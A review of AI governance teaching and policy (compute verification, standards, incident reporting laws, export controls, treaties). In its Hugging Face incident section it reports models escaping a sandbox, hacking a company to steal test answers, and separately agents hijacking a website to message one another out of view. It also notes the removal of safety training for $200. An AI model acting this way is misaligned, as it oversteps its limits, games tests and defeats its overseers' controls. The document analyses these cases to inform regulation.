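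1. Governments monitor the small number of factories that make advanced chips, and enter each chip's serial number and owner in a shared directory.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the piece of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. The software also saves a hash of the copy, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered it.
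3. The developer keeps a "transcript" of every training run, with the settings, the data in the order used, and copies of the whole model at intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of this material, so the developer's secrets stay private.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the saved hashes.
5. On a sealed set of computers that both sides trust, the developer produces the transcript that goes with each hash. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether they get nearly the same model. If they do, they can check whether the run used too much compute or forbidden data, or produced a model with prohibited abilities.

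The plan is practical only if inspectors need to check just a small sample of chips. Suppose a developer uses some of the world's ten million H100s to train a model with 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. Even at full speed, the run takes about 49,000 chips, or 0.49 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a copy once every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one during the run. The probability q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore about 0.0047.

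The chance that s random picks all miss is (1 − q)ˢ. To reduce this to 10 per cent, inspectors must check s = log(0.1) / log(1 − q) chips, or about 490 a month and 6,000 a year. Finding a run the size of Chinchilla among the same ten million chips would take 1.3 million inspections a year. Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips three times as fast would take 232,000 inspections, a year's work for about 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

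These figures apply only to training runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, because a copy of the model saved before the run reached the legal limit does not prove a violation.

The fifth step is the weakest part of the plan. Nobody had a reliable way to tell a real transcript from a skilful fake, and other researchers had already defeated an earlier method that Shavit drew on. He suggested that developers could commit to their data and settings before training, which would make it much harder to invent a false history afterwards. But he saw no obvious way to extend this to forms of reinforcement learning in which a model generates its own data as it learns by trial and error. Developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning since 2023, so this gap now looks more serious.

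The plan has other practical problems. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and until inspectors can distinguish that from AI training, some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit presented the plan as a set of research problems that, if solved, would make verification possible. He also limited it to training. Once somebody has made a forbidden model, they can copy it without leaving a trace on any monitored chip.

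### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore take 10²⁵ in about two years at the low end of that range, or about seven months at the high end. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

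Sastry and colleagues answer that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper, but the most capable model will still come from one of a few big spenders, whom regulators can watch. Everybody else then has time to prepare before that ability becomes cheap. BlueDot Impact gave the example of defenders using a model that is good at hacking to repair software before criminals get a similar one.

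Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available in under a year, so compute governance may give governments only a few months' warning. That is useful, but a permanent ban on a dangerous ability would need much more. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of a lasting halt, accepts that it would probably require restrictions on AI research itself, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers about their work.

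Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. The US order therefore set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequences. This is a sensible fix, but it requires regulators to know in advance which subjects are dangerous.

A developer might also hide a large run by spreading it over many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run have to exchange updates constantly. Researchers have been reducing that need, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning requires fewer exchanges. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a competent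 adversary might disguise it. A developer who split up a run would still need 29,000 H100s by the estimate above, so a good chip registry could catch what data centre inspections miss.

Compute spent after the main training run is harder to deal with. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a huge body of text, then train it further for particular skills. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, since the later stages usually added about 1 per cent. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how, from about September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models made the later stages far more productive. With these methods, developers could match an older model's performance using roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

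Better accounting solves part of this problem. The EU's rule already counts the later stages. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that when a developer uses a large model to train a small one, the small model's total should include the compute that went into both.

Measuring training compute cannot capture what happens when people run the model. A reasoning model often does better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this and other developments make the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", and therefore recommends keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding rules for the use of models. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of this extra computation may need large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. That is plausible while a developer keeps a model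 private, but less reassuring once the model is public. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

The remaining objection is that compute governance creates records and powers that could be stolen or abused. A regulator with records of every large training run would hold secrets that spies and competitors want. Hackers could take over a remote off switch. Officials who allocate compute could favour their friends, and an authoritarian government could use the same tools against its opponents. As safeguards, Heim and colleagues propose that governments leave small-scale computing alone, check the identities only of customers who buy large amounts directly, and impose controls in advance only for harms too great to compensate afterwards. They also recommend appeals, public reports and protection for whistleblowers.

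These safeguards would probably protect ordinary users, because few of them want as many as 29,000 chips. They would do less to restrain the regulator, since appeals and public reports only work if the same government respects them. The privacy objection also gets stronger as algorithms improve, because to control a given ability, a government has to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Shavit considered hardware enforcement at that point ethically unacceptable, and Barnett thinks it would probably be infeasible. So compute governance is easiest to defend as a temporary measure aimed at the largest developers, and its supporters need to explain what will replace it.

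### Does compute still track capability?

Compute governance assumes that training with more compute makes models more capable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes that general capabilities correlate strongly with training compute, but also with release date, and newer models tend to use more compute. The correlation alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from compute and how much from better methods.

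Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the formula above to estimate the compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of the score came from compute, from improvements shared by all developers, from the particular developer, and from factors specific to the model.

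At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best models' compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements were worth only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained just 32 per cent of the differences in score. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. These results support both sides of the argument about efficiency, since leading developers need enormous amounts of compute but others can reach earlier levels of performance with much less.

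The last leading model in that study was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, though Epoch AI judged that it had probably used less training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training alone would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI thought competition had left OpenAI too little time to apply its new methods to a larger model, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It therefore treated GPT-5 as an exception, but a regulator who ranked models by compute would still have misjudged GPT-5.

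It was also part of a wider slowdown. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, most of them used less than 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the former American threshold. The European threshold is low enough to have covered many of them.

Counting chips has also become less informative. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI no longer measures the capacity to run agents by operations per second alone, because memory and the connections between chips now matter so much. A chip registry would need to record these too.

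On this evidence, a very large training run is still a good sign that a model deserves attention, but a smaller one is weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023. This is consistent with using compute thresholds as a first filter, but it weakens the case for treaties that would rely on a single threshold for years.

### From main theme to optional reading

Compute took up less of the courses over time. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* listed the chip primer and Lennart Heim's introduction to compute governance in week 5 and Shavit's paper in week 6. In BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 course, Buchanan's triad moved to the third unit, *Foundations of AI Governance*. The summary of the 2024 paper became one of eight main readings in BlueDot Impact's *Proposals to Govern AI*, alongside readings on company commitments and international institutions.

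The 2026 course lists the full paper as optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Plan S vs Plan A*, an exercise in which participants choose between a moratorium on frontier development and continued progress under verified safety conditions. They have 50 minutes for the main readings, which include the summary of a verification plan and an outline of a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. That treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Participants still judge plans that depend on controlling compute, but they no longer have to read the paper that explains the risks and limits of doing so.

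A student course at MIT has kept compute governance in its core material. The learning objectives for its seventh week, *AI Governance & Liability*, include explaining how governments can use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement, and where the approach falls short.

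## Standards and regulation: from good practice to binding law

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to examine, but they need standards to determine what those developers should be doing. BlueDot Impact taught the subject in 2023 with a primer that defined standards as formal specifications of best practices, and regulations as requirements established by governments. A standard might set out how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Companies can ignore it unless a law, a contract or the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to follow it.

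### How a standard becomes binding

Committees of technical experts usually set standards by agreeing on a specification. Inspectors, auditors or testing laboratories then check whether a product or company meets it. The International Organization for Standardization alone has over 24,000 standards, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what AI could learn from other industries. Progress on AI standards has been slow. Experts disagree about what counts as AI, which makes it hard to agree on measurements, and a standard written for one kind of system may soon be out of date.

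The most direct way to make a standard binding is to write it into law. A legislature typically passes general rules and leaves the details to an agency, which can adopt an existing standard. Speakers at the workshop said that the US workplace safety agency's seven-stage process for making a rule can take 10 to 12 years. At that pace, an AI rule begun when GPT-4 came out in 2023 would arrive between 2033 and 2035.

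Governments can also make compliance a condition of their purchasing contracts. This needs no general law, but it only affects companies that want the contracts.

Liability for the damage their systems cause gives AI companies a reason to follow good practice even where no rule describes it, and courts can compare their conduct with published standards. The primer pointed out that a company can pay only what it has, and only after the damage is done, so liability might not prevent a massive, irreversible disaster. It may also be hard to establish who is liable. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may give no clear answer when an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, and that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to use the main US anti-hacking statute against the developers.

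BlueDot Impact listed five practices that AI standards could cover: testing models for dangerous abilities, reviewing training plans before a run begins, protecting models from theft, releasing them gradually through a monitored service, and training them to refuse catastrophic requests. It said that none of these methods was technically mature in August 2023. Much of the debate that year was therefore about how to bind companies to standards that were still unfinished.

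### The scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the most detailed proposal in the 2023 course. Its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included Yonadav Shavit, who designed the inspection plan for training runs, and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted special rules for general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon or evading human control. They did not think any model then in use was that dangerous, but thought the next generation might be.

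Most AI rules at the time, whether proposed or in force, dealt with particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. The authors gave three reasons why this would not be enough for frontier models:

- **Unexpected capabilities:** A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, but a specific skill can appear suddenly, although researchers dispute how often this happens. Users also discover new abilities after release. They found, for example, that some models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step.
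- **Deployment safety:** Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Many abilities are also both useful and harmful, depending on facts the developer cannot see. The same skill at persuasive writing serves an advertiser and a propagandist.
- **Proliferation:** Finished models spread easily. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

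The three problems make one another worse. A company could release a model without knowing that it had a dangerous skill, find that its safeguards did not cover that skill, and be unable to recall the copies. A regulator who waited for somebody to use the model in a hospital or a power station would then be too late, so the rules have to apply while the developer is still building it.

The paper proposed three building blocks. The first was a process for setting standards, involving safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives as well as companies. EU product law offered a precedent. Since the 1980s it has set broad requirements and relied on technical standards to define what phrases such as "sufficiently robust" mean in practice.

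Next, governments would need to know what developers were doing, through registration, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The last building block was compliance, for which the paper described increasingly strict options. A government could start by encouraging voluntary certification. If that was not enough, it could give an authority the power to investigate companies, name offenders publicly and fine them. The strictest option was licensing, under which a company would need permission before it acted.

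A licence to deploy a model would resemble approval for a new drug. A licence to develop one is more unusual, but the authors found parallels in the rules for testing experimental aircraft and for keeping dangerous pathogens in American laboratories. They thought a deployment licence might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release and the developer's staff might already be using it. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and said that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

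They also sketched what the standards might require. Developers would assess each model's dangerous abilities and how reliably they could control it, let outside experts examine it, and repeat the assessment as new information came in. The results would determine how they released it:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra restrictions |
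| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | Release with careful monitoring, for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risks in some uses | Check customers' identities and block the dangerous uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | Keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it |

### Capture, weak tests and open models

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who had given feedback on the proposal, published a long reply within days. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, any more than they can make a pen that is impossible to misuse. He thought the only way to prevent misuse was to deny people the full model and give them a narrow service like ChatGPT instead, which would leave the full power of the technology with a few companies. If AI became as powerful as the proposal's supporters feared,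 he argued, everybody who cared about money or power would try to steal those models, train their own for about $100 million, or get a job at the companies and agencies in control. He also warned that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard preferred to regulate what people do with AI. He supported rules for high-risk applications and compulsory disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He also thought open models, which anyone can download and modify, make society safer because far more people can look for threats and build defences.

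Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They suggested guarding against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, through independent expertise, consultation with many interest groups, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. They accepted that licensing could centralise power, and wanted governments to act against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems. They also listed abuse by governments as a danger, but mostly left open what checks would prevent it.

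The paper gives these problems little space, considering how much power a licensing authority would have. One of its co-authors later agreed that it should have said more about centralisation, but complained that Howard had not addressed the opposite possibility, that an AI system might turn out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote. When asked whether it would be right to publish such a system, Howard had replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

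The waiting period is hard to apply because few people know enough to do either job. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out California's AI law, lists contributors and advisers who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture need not involve corruption. But a regulator who refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would struggle to find staff who understood it.

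Anderljung and colleagues called publishing models openly an important public good but recommended an exception for the most dangerous ones. They compared this with security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is limited because a software company can often finish a repair in weeks, whereas nobody knows when the world will be ready for a model that helps people design pathogens, so a restriction meant to be temporary might last indefinitely.

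The paper largely conceded the objection that tests were immature. Evaluations of dangerous abilities mostly relied on people improvising ways to provoke bad behaviour, and a shallow audit could give false reassurance. The paper proposed investing in tests first and leaving the strictest enforcement until later. That is sensible as long as the tests mature before the dangerous models arrive. If the models come first, a licensing authority would have to either approve them on weak evidence or refuse everything.

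### From proposals to people with authority

*Unit 4* of BlueDot Impact's 2023 course, the week on standards and regulation, mostly covered proposed rules. The main readings took an hour and 40 minutes and included the primer, *Frontier AI Regulation* and two texts on safety evaluations. Participants learned about actual law from the primer's short account of recent developments and from optional readings. There was little law to teach. According to the primer, China was close to adopting sweeping rules for public-facing generative AI, the EU was close to passing a law that would mostly exclude generative AI, and some American senators were trying to get started on regulation.

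BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 course had a unit on policy tools and another, Unit 5, on existing law. The main readings for Unit 5 took two hours and 20 minutes and included a survey of regulation, a tracker of laws around the world, a comparison of national strategies and an article about the veto of an AI safety bill in California. Optional readings included summaries of the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's regulations, as well as the OECD and UNESCO principles.

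By 2026, participants in BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* were mapping existing institutions and distinguishing the legal authority to act from the people, access and technical capacity needed to do so. The organisers tell participants that most institutions have one without the other. The reading on the UK, for instance, covers what the country can do internationally through its AI Security Institute without passing a new law. The institute is respected for its research on what models can do, but that does not give it the authority to order a company to change anything.

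This is a better question for someone about to start work in government. It also requires more knowledge, since participants must know what they want an office to do before they can judge whether it has enough capacity. The unit begins with a case in which both authority and capacity were in doubt.

### Did anybody have to report the Hugging Face incident?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own test of the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and was running the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Apparently without any human telling them to, the models exploited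 a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether American law required OpenAI to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws that make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents", and all three use the same definition. It has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nothing of that kind had happened. The fourth covers deception by a model, and it applies only if three conditions are all met:

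1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The manner in which it happened shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

It is arguable whether the first condition was met. The models got past restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But their behavior could also be read as using every means available to solve the task. It is not clear from the public reports whether they tried to hide it. The second condition is probably easier to satisfy. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

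Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability increases what an AI agent could do, but so does almost every improvement in AI, and this incident was a long way from mass injury or enormous property damage. They concluded that the laws arguably did not apply, though this was unclear. IAPS, an AI policy institute, thought in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell below the threshold in all three states.

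Only California's law was in force. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California then said that the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, said the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, whose veto participants had read about in the 2024–25 course.

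The basic flaw in the definition is that the law requires a report only when it is already known whether a model deceived its developer or whether its behaviour points to a greater risk of catastrophe. Finding that out takes an investigation, and officials need a report to know that there is something to investigate. Even a compulsory report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary. It would not have shown how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received, or how long OpenAI took to notice the attack.

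Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected or dangerous behaviour and serious security failures before anyone gets hurt, including when they involve unreleased models. An agency could refine the categories and demand more information. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, wrote in October 2026 that by one account there had been tens of thousands of cases of similar misbehaviour at frontier laboratories. No state agency could investigate them all. Arnold and Llerena's proposals would help by letting companies combine many incidents in a periodic report, or send a brief notice first and the details later, but the agency would still need people who could tell which reports mattered.

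The incident also weakens Howard's argument that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model causes harm only when used. He could fairly reply that OpenAI was using its models when it tested them. But the harm occurred at the developer, before one of the two models had any customers, and a law that covered only applications in places such as hospitals and banks would not have covered it. Anderljung and colleagues had cited internal use as one reason to regulate development.

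### The law in late 2026

European law was clearer than Californian law, which apparently did not require OpenAI to report the escape of its models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the European AI Office.

The table compares the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models with the three state laws.

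| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent checks | The AI Office can evaluate models | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Annual audits, from 2028 |

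The EU has come closest to the middle level of enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues described, in which an authority can investigate and punish. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

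The office's capacity is more modest. The Next Web reported that the unit in charge of these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect on 2 August. The wording of the duty to report is also open to dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a separate case from the spring of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website and used it to message one another. The Commission later confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was an undue delay.

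The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and education, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. The Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. As a result, the makers of the largest generative models now face enforcement before many companies that use AI in sensitive settings do, which is almost the reverse of what the primer predicted in 2023.

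California chose a lighter approach, which the Carnegie guide calls "trust but verify". Developers design and publish their own safety practices, and the state can check whether their claims are true. This helps with the shortage of mature standards, because each company writes its own, and it produces evidence for stricter laws later. But companies that promise less can comply more easily. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI may therefore have broken the law.

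New York and Illinois copied most of this approach. Their laws also depend partly on company size. For example, New York's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued for going further and regulating the developer as a whole, perhaps based on its spending on research or computing power. A regulator could then examine issues that are not specific to one model, such as the protection of secret algorithms or the risk of sabotage by staff.

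Illinois added the first compulsory independent audits in the United States. Developers there must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). This addresses part of the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing such information, even though the federal government usually has the expertise and authority to deal with national security threats.

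China relies more on standards. BlueDot Impact describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as governing through standards and evaluations rather than statute, which should make it easier to revise. Such a framework binds a company only where another rule refers to it, though ignoring it might still be risky. China also has binding rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

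Of the measures in the 2023 proposal, reporting has made the most progress into law and licensing the least. Neither the EU nor the three states require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

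The US government had already found another way to control releases. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called export controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. They affected the companies much as a deployment licence would, but without the published safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues had wanted a licensing authority to apply.

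## International coordination: export controls, treaties and deterrence

The AI laws in Europe and the American states apply only to companies that do business there. A company elsewhere could train a dangerous model without breaking them, and that model could harm people anywhere. To address this, the 2023 course taught a strategy in which a "cautious coalition" of countries would first gain and keep a lead in AI, then use treaties to bring in everyone else.

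### The cautious coalition

BlueDot Impact named three ways for the coalition to keep its lead. Export controls stop rivals from buying the best chips. Information security stops them from stealing finished models, which would erase the lead even if they lacked the chips. Immigration policy attracts researchers who might otherwise work for a competitor.

The coalition would then use its lead to work on safety. Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield*, one of the readings, discusses the risk that if a cautious developer holds back a system, a careless one may deploy something similar first. The cautious developer's lead limits how long it can run tests before that happens, so a lead of a year rather than three months gives it up to nine more months for testing.

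So the strategy needs a long lead and a leader willing to slow down, and neither is certain. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the US government's plan sparks nationalistic competition and deliberately undermines regulation at home and abroad. A country that follows such a plan may well keep its lead, but not for the purpose the course intended.

Aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, could also take a very long time. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said he thought a few months would probably not be enough and was not sure a decade would be.

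The second stage was meant to deal with this. If rivals joined the coalition, nobody would need to stay ahead of them. But governments don't want foreign inspectors to learn their secrets, so the course taught verification methods that reveal very little. Participants read Shavit's plan for inspecting training runs and Ben Garfinkel's survey of cryptographic tools, some of which let a person prove a claim about data without showing the data.

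The two stages conflict because the coalition uses export controls to keep a rival weak, then asks the same rival to trust it. Controls also give the rival a reason to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor. However, a country that is losing has more to gain from a truce. Someone who co-wrote a proposed US–China deal made this point in reply to the critique *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, and the same logic implies that the leader has less to gain. Controls could therefore make China keener on an agreement and the United States less keen. They are most useful for bargaining if the coalition says in advance what would make it lift them, and would actually do so.

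### What export controls have achieved

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Whether the restrictions worked depends on how success is measured. American export law requires officials to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls affect its development at home, and how well they limit its spread. Cremean (2025) applies these criteria and finds that controls on AI software have limited effectiveness, which is unsurprising because people can copy software.

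Controls on hardware have more leverage because China seems to be far behind in chips, as Epoch AI's comparison of data centres suggested. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China deal assumes that the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8 per cent.

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* summarises an article by Nathan Lambert, who says that open models consistently trail the best closed models by six to nine months and that Chinese laboratories dominate open model development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if only the United States stopped development,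 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

A roughly tenfold advantage in compute has therefore coincided with a lead of less than a year. This may be partly because followers learn from leaders. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and the compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly. The hardware gap could matter more later, because a country with ten times the chips can run far more copies of a model, and those copies might do AI research.

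These figures cannot show how much of the gap the controls caused, since nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. Enforcement has also been uneven. Smugglers have moved chips into China, and Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove controls on its chips. Kokotajlo's wish list for policymakers includes "enforcing or repealing" the controls, which suggests he sees little value in enforcing them only partly. In MIT's *Week 7*, students read an article on how the controls "have (and haven't)" curbed Chinese AI, then must assess how effective they have been.

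If export controls have gained any time, it is probably months rather than years. That is too little for the first stage of the 2023 strategy to succeed without the second.

### Four kinds of international institution

A treaty usually needs an organisation to run it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes four such organisations. The paper is an optional reading in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*.

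| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement about opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | The science is young and changes quickly |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency | The countries that matter most may not join |
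| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Useful and dangerous abilities may spread together |
| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers and compute for safety research | CERN | It needs companies' models and may take away their safety staff |

The precedents are least applicable to AI where companies own what the institution needs. The IPCC reviews decades of published research, but much of the evidence about frontier models is private. Physicists at CERN can share their results freely because they don't study commercial products, whereas a joint AI safety laboratory would have to study products worth billions.

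The first body already exists in part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that 33 countries contributed to the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. The paper also describes plans that merge the second and fourth bodies. Under one draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

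Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less centralised system in which companies could continue to build models above a compute threshold, but a network of national safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. The institutes would face the same problem as a national licensing authority, and a pause might also harm one member much more than the others.

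Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects some AI institutions to have universal membership and others to be small groups of like-minded countries. A cautious coalition is attractive because a small group can agree sooner, but it would leave out the countries that most need inspecting.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nearly every plan for AI treaties borrows from the control of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips with uranium, since states that secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons. The comparison works for counting and tracking, since chips and uranium are both physical goods that few countries can produce in the necessary form.

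The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI works less well once the weapon or model has been built. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while the owner of a finished AI model can copy it as often as they like. Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which helps them judge whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb, but they have no comparable measurement for an AI model.

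The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an example of a treaty that has been useful despite partial failure. Most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. These failures were tolerable because a few more nuclear states did not end the world. A treaty on superintelligence with a similar record would be a disaster if a single misaligned system could do so.

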